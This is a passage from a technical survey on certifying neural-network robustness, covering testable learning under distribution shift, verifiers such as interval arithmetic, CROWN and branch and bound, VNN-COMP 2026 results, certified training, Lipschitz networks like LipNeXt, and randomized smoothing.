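The selective learner of Goldwasser and colleagues needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in a class, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan sought guarantees that an efficient algorithm can meet. In their model, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner either accepts the target batch and outputs a classifier, or rejects the whole batch. If it accepts, the classifier's target error must be at most ε. If source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must accept. Both requirements hold with high probability. When no classifier in the class is perfect on both distributions, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of λ plus ε, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

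One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of input values, such as the average of x₁² or of x₁x₂. Suppose the source is a standard Gaussian distribution and the true boundary is a flat surface 5 units from the origin, in an unknown direction. Only about 3 in 10 million source inputs lie beyond the boundary, and the learner has seen none of them, so all its labels are "low". Without the test, every target input could lie beyond the boundary. But if the target's average squared value in every direction is also 1, at most 1/25, or 4%, of its inputs can be 5 or more units out in any given direction. If the average fourth power also matches the Gaussian value of 3, the limit falls to 3/625, or about 0.5%. A classifier that always answers "low" is then right on at least 99.5% of target inputs, however else the target differs from the source.

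For more complicated rules, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so if enough moments of the source and target match, polynomials that are close on the source are close on the target too. The proof also needs one polynomial that stays above the true rule and one that stays below it at every possible input, including inputs nobody anticipated. These two polynomials must be close together on the source.

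The number of moments grows quickly with their degree. An image with 3,072 values has 4.7 million moments of degree 2 or less and 3.7 trillion of degree 4 or less. The table gives running times for target error ε in d dimensions, omitting logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Rule to be learned | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the origin, noisy labels allowed | Gaussian or similar | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
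| Any flat boundary, perfect labels | Gaussian | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Any flat boundary, noisy labels allowed | Gaussian | d to a power of order 1/ε² |
| Any convex region, perfect labels | Gaussian | at least exponential in d |

Without a shift, learning a convex region takes time exponential in only about √d. Having to certify the target therefore makes the problem much harder, even with perfect labels.

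*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, specifically networks that predict numbers instead of classes. The algorithms require source inputs with thin tails and labels that are bounded or nearly so, but they place no condition on the target inputs. They run in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units if the source inputs are bounded and meet an additional condition on how they spread.

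The figure is far worse for more general networks. With 128 units in a single hidden layer and a target error of 0.1, the formula for bounded inputs gives about 2 to the power 29,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also fits its own polynomial-based predictor rather than certifying an already trained network. The results show that guarantees for networks under arbitrary shifts are possible in principle, but they don't cover the image classifiers in use today.

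The 2026 paper by Klivans, Patel and colleagues suggests that even a better algorithm could not do without the assumptions on the source. It proves that if the source can be any distribution, rejecting whole batches is computationally about as hard as refusing individual inputs, which is called selective learning. Whenever a learner rejects a batch, it has detected a difference between source and target. By amplifying this difference, one can divide the input space into regions and refuse inputs only in regions where target inputs are far more common than source inputs. Other researchers had already shown that selective learning is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for flat boundaries with a wide margin, so rejecting whole batches is hard for the same reason.

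The same paper avoids the problem for flat boundaries by letting the learner ask for the correct label of any input it chooses before it sees the target batch. The learner can then learn selectively in reasonable time, with no assumption about either distribution. For medical scans, this would mean asking a doctor to label artificial images, many of which may have no meaningful label.

Stavropoulos narrows the uncertainty about how much computation learning requires. Under his stricter standard, learning any flat boundary with noisy labels and Gaussian source inputs takes computation that grows at least as fast as d raised to a power of order 1/ε. This lower bound holds for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, which include most standard methods. The best known algorithm still needs d raised to a power of order 1/ε².

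### Shifts of limited size

Many shifts move inputs a little instead of replacing them, as when a camera ages. The Wasserstein distance measures such a shift as the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into another. If this distance is at most ρ and every input keeps its correct label as it moves, we can bound the target error with the margins of the source inputs. Let m be an input's margin, counted as 0 if the classifier already gets the input wrong. For any length γ that we choose,

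target error ≤ average of max(0, 1 − m/γ) over the source + ρ/γ.

The quantity being averaged is 1 at every error and falls gradually to 0 at a distance γ from the nearest change of label. It changes by at most 1/γ per unit of distance, so moving the inputs by an average distance of ρ raises its average by at most ρ/γ.

For inputs spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and a classifier that correctly changes its label at 0.5, a shift of ρ = 0.01 gives a bound of 20% at γ = 0.1. The bound is exact, because moving all the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 just across the boundary gives an average movement of 0.01 over all inputs. If every input could move by at most 0.01, only 2% of them could cross. A limit on the average movement is much weaker than a limit on each input's movement, because it allows the whole shift to be concentrated on the inputs closest to the boundary.

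We rarely know the margins of a real network, but certificates for single inputs can replace them. The result is then weaker but still valid. It needs only an average over the source distribution, so it is consistent with Bastounis and colleagues' finding that certifying a sample does not protect each future input. Estimating that average from 10,000 fresh test images adds about 1.2 percentage points of sampling error at 95% confidence.

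The guarantee is weak even for shifts that people would consider minor. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level out of 255 moves it by 0.22 in the ℓ2 norm. If all predictions were correct and had a certificate of 0.25, the upper bound on the error rate for an average shift of this size would be 87%. If we also knew that each image had moved by only 0.22, the individual certificates would rule out any error.

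Measuring ρ is also difficult. The number of samples needed to estimate a Wasserstein distance generally grows exponentially with the dimension. We also cannot tell from unlabelled target images whether the correct labels stayed the same when the inputs moved, and λ is impossible to measure for the same reason.

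## How can a program prove that no nearby input changes the prediction?

The last guarantee against small shifts needed certificates for single inputs, which a verifier can provide. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the prediction is stable. It is sound if it never certifies an unstable prediction. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample, an input within the radius that gets a different label. An incomplete one may return "unknown" however long it runs.

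A complete verifier can also measure a margin, as Brau and colleagues point out. If we know the margin is between 0 and 0.1, testing radius 0.05 halves the range. Ten tests narrow the range to a width of about 0.0001.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and the score

y = 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a).

Only one of the two ReLU units can be positive at a time, so y equals 1 minus the distance between a and b. Suppose the network answers "same" when y is above 0.7 and "different" otherwise. At a = b = 0.5, y is 1, so the answer is "same". To prove this answer is stable at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, we must show that y stays above 0.7 while a and b each vary between 0.4 and 0.6. They can differ by at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.8 and the answer is stable. With more than two classes, a verifier must show that the predicted class's score minus each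 other class's score stays above zero.

We can't see the answer this easily in a deep network, so a verifier needs a mechanical method. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer. Here a − b and b − a each lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2, and y is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This bound is valid but too low to prove that y stays above 0.7, because the calculation lets both ReLUs equal 0.2 at once, which would require a to be both larger and smaller than b.

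Interval arithmetic takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but its errors build up. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, cites findings that the error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Why exact answers can take so long

An exact method can describe each ReLU unit with linear constraints and an on/off switch. Let z be the unit's input, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, let h be its output, and let the switch d be 0 or 1. The constraints are

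h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, and h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The constraints force h = z if d = 1 and h = 0 if d = 0. The rest of the network is already linear. We then add the constraint y ≤ 0.7 and use a solver to look for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the prediction is stable.

Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But if k units could be either on or off within the radius, there are up to 2^k combinations.

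Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with the proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always finds one quickly, if it exists, would also quickly solve a huge range of other problems that have resisted every attempt. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that turn 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. We can build one of the same size as follows:

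1. Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For the clause "p or not q or r", add a unit that computes ReLU(q − p − r). It outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. For each variable x, add two units that compute x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises fractional values.
4. Let the score be the sum of all these terms.

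The score is 0 only at inputs that satisfy the formula and positive everywhere else. Suppose the label changes only where the score is 0. Step 3 ensures that the score at the centre of the cube is not 0, so the prediction there is stable at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 exactly when the formula has no solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations of true and false to consider.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and particular problems can be much easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of the 3-SAT problems, which had up to 100 variables.

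### Replacing units with straight lines

Interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above 0.5z + 0.1, the line that meets it at both ends of the range. Applying this to both units gives

y ≥ 1 − [0.5(a − b) + 0.1] − [0.5(b − a) + 0.1] = 0.8.

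The terms in a and b cancel, so the bound is exact and proves that the prediction is stable. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works backwards from the output of a deep network. At each layer it replaces every ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of its weight, until it has a linear bound in terms of the input. Because this bound is linear, its lowest value over an ℓ∞ ball is easy to calculate.

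Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU. We need these lines to find an upper limit on y. The limit is 1.2 if we use slope 1 for one unit and 0 for the other, but equal slopes lower it to 1, the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as it can.

Better slopes can't always close the gap. Consider another network on the same square of inputs:

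w = 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

Both ReLUs are largest when a = 0.6, where they equal 0.6 − b and b − 0.4. These add up to 0.2, so the lowest value of w is 0.8. But at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, both units have the input 0.1, and the upper line allows each of them an output of 0.15, so the relaxation permits w = 0.7. No relaxation that treats the units separately can rule this out, because 0.15 is a permitted output for each unit on its own. Letting each switch in the exact constraints take any value between 0 and 1 gives the best relaxation of this kind.

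A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints on several units together. Here, the two outputs never add up to more than 0.2 anywhere in the square, and adding that constraint raises the bound on w to 0.8. Finding useful constraints is difficult in a large network, since 1,000 units already form almost 500,000 pairs.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound computes a quick bound and, if it is too weak, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For y, we can split on the sign of a − b. If a ≥ b, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.8. The other case is the same with a and b swapped. After one split, even interval arithmetic proves that y stays above 0.7.

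Proving that w stays above 0.75 takes two splits with the straight-line bounds, because after the first split the bound in one of the cases is still too weak.

| Case | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Lower bound on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < b | 0 | at most 0.2 | 0.8 |
| a ≥ b | a − b | at most 0.5(a + b − 1) + 0.1 | 0.7 |
| a ≥ b and a + b < 1 | a − b | 0 | 0.8 |
| a ≥ b and a + b ≥ 1 | a − b | a + b − 1 | 0.8 |

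When every unit in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete, although it may need exponentially many cases. Good bounds let the verifier finish a case before splitting on every unit.

The bounds should also use the condition that defines each case. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.1 when a ≥ b. In this case y = 1 − (a − b), but over the whole square this expression reaches 1.2, at a point where a < b. Adding β(a − b) for any positive β still gives an upper bound on y, because the added term is never negative when a ≥ b. With β = 1, the sum is 1 everywhere. β-CROWN searches for good values of β, which is much faster than solving a linear program for every case.

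The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. Its developers also add constraints that each involve several units, called cutting planes. For smaller networks, they use an exact solver with on/off variables.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The annual verification competition gives the best public comparison. In 2026, its regular track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, on networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The people who proposed each benchmark set its time limits. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers wrote in two months mainly with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

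The table shows results for α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Screening of questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
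| CIFAR-10 photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in this table was among the easiest, partly because some of its problems changed only a single pixel. The small vision transformers were the hardest. They contain products and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their proposers had removed the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify.

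The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more units that can switch on or off. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of its problems, while SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, solved only 43%.

Across the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. So the advanced methods help mostly with proving stability, rather than finding errors. The comparison makes this benefit look somewhat larger than it is, because some benchmarks exclude inputs that CROWN alone can verify.

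Verifiers can have bugs too. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network to check it, but a tool can report stability without such evidence. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's results may be correct. Nobody found counterexamples to them, but the proposers had already removed most images that had any. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a checkable proof.

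### Training networks that are easier to verify

Adversarial training doesn't make networks easy to verify. In tests by Mao and colleagues, 72% of CIFAR-10 test images survived a strong attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on an adversarially trained network. Yet a complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten.

Certified training changes the training objective to make proofs easier. The basic version uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each other score, then minimises the loss calculated from those bounds. This loss is at least as large as the worst loss for any input within the radius. Training usually starts with a radius of 0 and increases it gradually, because starting at the full radius makes training unreliable.

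Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier work attributes this to the training loss, which is less smooth with tighter bounds and can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, one common version of CROWN uses a lower line of slope 1 if u is larger than −l, and of slope 0 otherwise. When the range of z changes from −0.20 to 0.21 to −0.21 to 0.20, the lower bound on ReLU(z) jumps from −0.20 to 0. Interval arithmetic gives 0 in both cases, which makes the loss smoother for gradient descent. Training also changes the network to suit the bounds, so a method that gives loose bounds on an ordinary network can give fairly tight ones on a network trained with it.

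The best methods now loosen the training objective further. SABR searches for an adversarial example and applies interval arithmetic only to a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial training loss. Neither objective is an upper bound on the worst loss, so a low value does not prove robustness. The proofs come from running a complete verifier on the trained network.

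The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 for the same seven-layer convolutional design. The last row is from Ladner and colleagues, and the others are from Mao and colleagues. Both groups allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image but used different verifiers.

| Training method | Accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
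| Interval bounds | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN combined with interval bounds | 67.6% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary training of this design gives 91.3% accuracy, so certification at 8/255 reduces accuracy by at least 34 percentage points. Intervals stay narrow only if the network avoids calculations in which large terms cancel, which probably excludes many accurate classifiers. Accuracy falls much less on MNIST, where the best network at radius 0.3 has 98.6% accuracy and 94.0% certified robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the best 2026 network has 41.9% accuracy and 28.4% certified robust accuracy, while ordinary training gives 48.0% accuracy.

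The CROWN combination's tighter bounds did slightly better than plain interval bounds at 2/255 and worse at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, suggest that many such comparisons depend on how well researchers tuned each method. They ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark to map the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. Older methods improved substantially, and at 8/255 each of the four methods they compared was best at some point along the trade-off. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Published certified accuracy for interval training at 8/255 was 35.0% in 2021, and the latest figure is only half a percentage point higher, although ordinary accuracy has risen from 48.9% to 57.2%.

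Most published figures are also too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate validation images instead, every trade-off on CIFAR-10 got worse. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, since they set aside a fifth of the training images for validation.

Even these networks take a lot of computation to verify. For the 2026 network at 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the test images, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. At 8/255 it ran out of time on only 1.3%, so better verification could raise certified accuracy only slightly, and the low accuracy there is mainly due to the trained networks themselves. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds barely affected comparisons between methods on CIFAR-10,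 and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

### When the computer rounds

The proofs above treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0 instead of 1. If a network computed its score this way, a proof that the score is always 1 would hold for real numbers but not for the program that runs the network. Doing the subtraction first would give 1, so processors that add numbers in different orders can also get different results.

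Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and rounding usually matters only when a score is very close to the threshold. But an attacker can search for inputs with scores that close. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that floating-point errors make safety-critical networks vulnerable.

Rounding can also make the verifier's calculations wrong. One fix is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value stays between them. Zhou and colleagues use it with arbitrary-precision numbers to bound Lipschitz constants. They acknowledge that this is too slow for large networks and suggest using it to check faster methods. PyRAT's developers say that their verifier, which came third in the competition, accounts for floating-point errors on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

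Outward rounding in the verifier doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, so the proof must also allow for the largest rounding error the deployed program could make. If that error is at most 0.001, proving that the real-number score stays above 0.701 guarantees that the computed score stays above 0.7. The error limit must hold for the hardware and order of operations that the deployed program uses.

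Accepting inputs slightly outside their limits can produce a counterexample to a true statement. In our first network, y is never below 0.8 on the square, but it can fall to 0.7998 if a and b may go 0.0001 beyond each edge. Earlier competitions allowed such small violations, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the software. An output that missed the required value by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but it could no longer overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on inputs extremely close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

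## How do Lipschitz bounds and added noise turn a prediction into a certificate?

A verifier has to analyze each input separately, which takes many minutes for some inputs. If we know a Lipschitz constant for the score function, we can certify an input with a single run of the network. Randomized smoothing doesn't require knowing anything about the network, but it runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each input. Lipschitz bounds and smoothing both mainly give radii in the ℓ2 norm.

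### From a score gap to a radius

Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L, so moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r moves the list of scores by at most Lr in the same norm. The prediction can change only if another score catches up with the largest one. The smallest change that closes a gap of m lowers the largest score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2. This moves the list of scores by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2, so the input has to move by at least m/(√2L). Brau and colleagues state the resulting certificate:

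radius = (largest score − second-largest score) / (√2 L).

If the two largest scores are 3 and 1 and L is 1, the radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The other classes have lower scores, so they need a larger change to overtake the top class. The earlier example on a line had no √2 because it compared a single score with a fixed threshold.

A large score gap doesn't guarantee a stable label unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a score gap of 10.2, but the gap disappears when the image moves about 0.07 towards the boundary. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a gap of only 0.34, but its certificate is 0.24.

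We can also use the inequality to decide when to refuse an input. Suppose a classifier answers only when the certificate is at least ε. Then an attacker can't get a wrong answer by moving a correctly labelled input by up to ε. If the classifier answers the altered input, the original lies within that input's certified radius, so both have the same label. The classifier also refuses every unaltered input with a certificate below ε. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Ordinary networks have no useful known Lipschitz constant, so the researchers estimate a local one. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, their detector refused 93.6% of unaltered images, and adversarial training lowered this to 32.2%. An estimated constant can be too small, so the guarantee covers only some of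 the attacks that the detector catches.

### Why multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound

If one layer magnifies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 5, the two together magnify them by at most 15. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the layer constants gives a valid bound for the whole network, but usually a loose one, because different layers stretch different directions most.

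If one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the next multiplies the second by 10, the product of their Lipschitz constants is 100, but together they multiply every distance by exactly 10. Eight of these layers, alternating, have a true constant of 10,000 and a product of 100 million. Dividing each layer's weights by 10 brings the product down to 1, but the true constant falls to 0.0001 and the score gaps shrink by the same factor, so the certificates are still 10,000 times too small.

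In a real network, the certified radius can be too small to be useful. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues' bounds multiply to about 790,000, so a score gap of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009. Changing one colour value by a single grey level moves an image more than 400 times that far.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the mismatch because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which is also the product of the layer constants.

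The operations between the linear layers also affect the score gaps. ReLU erases the differences between negative values, which shrinks the gaps while the Lipschitz bound stays at 1. Taking absolute values or sorting values within small groups loses less information. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks built from norm-constrained layers and sorting can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. ReLU networks can too if each layer adds its result to its input, although the proof covers only a single output score.

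Training still has to produce large score gaps, because an accurate network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 may have certified radii close to zero. The usual remedy is to subtract √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that training favors gaps large enough to certify radius ε.

### Scaling up with LipNeXt

Keeping weight matrices orthogonal during training takes extra computation. A penalty can make them approximately orthogonal, but not exactly. A formula can convert any matrix into an orthogonal one, but training must then evaluate that formula at every step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts with orthogonal matrices and makes each update a small rotation.

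Computing an exact rotation requires an infinite series, so the training method keeps only the first few terms when the update is small. For the smallest updates, it stops after the squared term, which stretches lengths by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. These errors would add up over many updates, so after each pass through the data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

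LipNeXt has no convolutions. A filter that acts on a single channel and preserves every distance can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, provided the image is at least about twice as wide as the filter. Hu and colleagues therefore use shifts directly. Each block of the network does the following:

1. Add a learned number at each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
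2. Mix the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, leaving the rest in place.
4. Mix the channels again with another orthogonal matrix and add a constant to each.
5. Take absolute values in three-quarters of the channels.

None of these steps can increase a distance, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, since the network could no longer combine neighbouring positions. The design also avoids attention, the main component of transformers, because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

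Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified robust accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, accuracy rose from 22.9% for about 64 million parameters to 26.2% for 256 million and 30.0% for one billion. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less. Accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

The next table covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. LiResNet and BRONet are Lipschitz networks that predate LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each of the two radii, so each certified figure comes from the same network as the accuracy to its left.

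| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 | Accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

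At radius 1, LipNeXt does much better than LiResNet. At 36/255, it beats BRONet trained with generated images by only half a percentage point, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images here, so it might improve with them. The gains from size are consistent with the law of robustness, and two billion parameters is well below Bubeck and Sellke's speculative estimate for ImageNet.

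These radii are small. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a radius of 1 allows one colour value to go from its minimum to its maximum, or every value to change by about two-thirds of a grey level.

Larger networks can also overfit. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. A version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy when its training data also included images from a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise).

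### When the constant is wrong

The certified radius is inversely proportional to L, so underestimating L makes every radius too large. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer's matrix to a vector and approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early and the estimate for each of eight layers is 5% too low, the certified radii are about 50% too large.

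Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues found flaws that an attacker could exploit in the reference program for GloRo, an earlier method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a large share of them. Gram iteration, an alternative to the power method, approaches the Lipschitz constant from above, so stopping early only makes the certificates smaller.

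LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers that have only two or three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, as well as on the final division.

### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues introduced the standard form of randomized smoothing in 2019. It starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give to a noisy copy. No formula gives these probabilities for a deep network, so we have to estimate them by sampling. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure:

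1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a large fresh batch, often 10,000 to 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α, often set to 0.001.
4. If p is at most ½, refuse to answer. Otherwise return the candidate with radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

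Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. The second batch must be new because the candidate label may have been the most common in the first batch partly by chance.

The proof finds the base classifier for which moving the input does the most damage:

1. Suppose noisy copies of an input x are labelled "cat" with probability p. The inputs labelled "cat" form a region, whose shape we don't know.
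2. Move the centre of the noise by a distance r. The region that loses the most probability consists of the points furthest back from the direction of movement, because their probability falls most relative to its old value. This region is a half-space, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement.
3. For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x.
4. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead, so the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is above ½ as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and a class with more than half the probability wins.

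Step 4 also gives a Lipschitz bound. Moving the input by r lowers Φ⁻¹ of the winning probability by at most r/σ and, by symmetry, raises it by at most the same amount. This quantity therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ with respect to the input, however unstable the base classifier is. It equals 0 when the probability is ½, so dividing it by 1/σ gives the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). If we also have an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several classes.

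We could skip Φ⁻¹ and use the probability itself, whose Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.4/σ. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this would certify a radius of only 0.61. The probability can change fastest near ½ and much more slowly near 1, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this.

More noise allows larger radii but can also remove correct answers. Suppose the base classifier gives a label only within a flat strip. That label wins the vote at the strip's centre only if the strip is wider than about 1.35σ. Smoothing therefore removes narrow strips of errors, but also equally narrow strips where an unusual label is right.

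### The number of votes limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, we can't conclude that p is 1. If the true probability is p, then n votes are unanimous with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals α, which is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ.

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
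|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 to a million votes takes ten times as much computation but increases the limit on the certified radius by only 14%. To certify much larger radii, we need more noise.

### Removing the noise first

Noise with σ = 0.5 is severe when pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise has a typical ℓ2 norm of 194, about 100 times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify. But in the direction of an attack, the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.5.

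Ordinary networks can't classify such images. In Lin and colleagues' tests at this noise level, a smoothed ImageNet network had an accuracy of 0.4% when trained without noise and 56.5% when trained with it. Another solution is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model and then label the result with an ordinary network. The smoothing theorem covers this combination because it holds for any base classifier.

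*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy for this method on ImageNet, using 10,000 votes and combining a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with an image classifier of 305 million.

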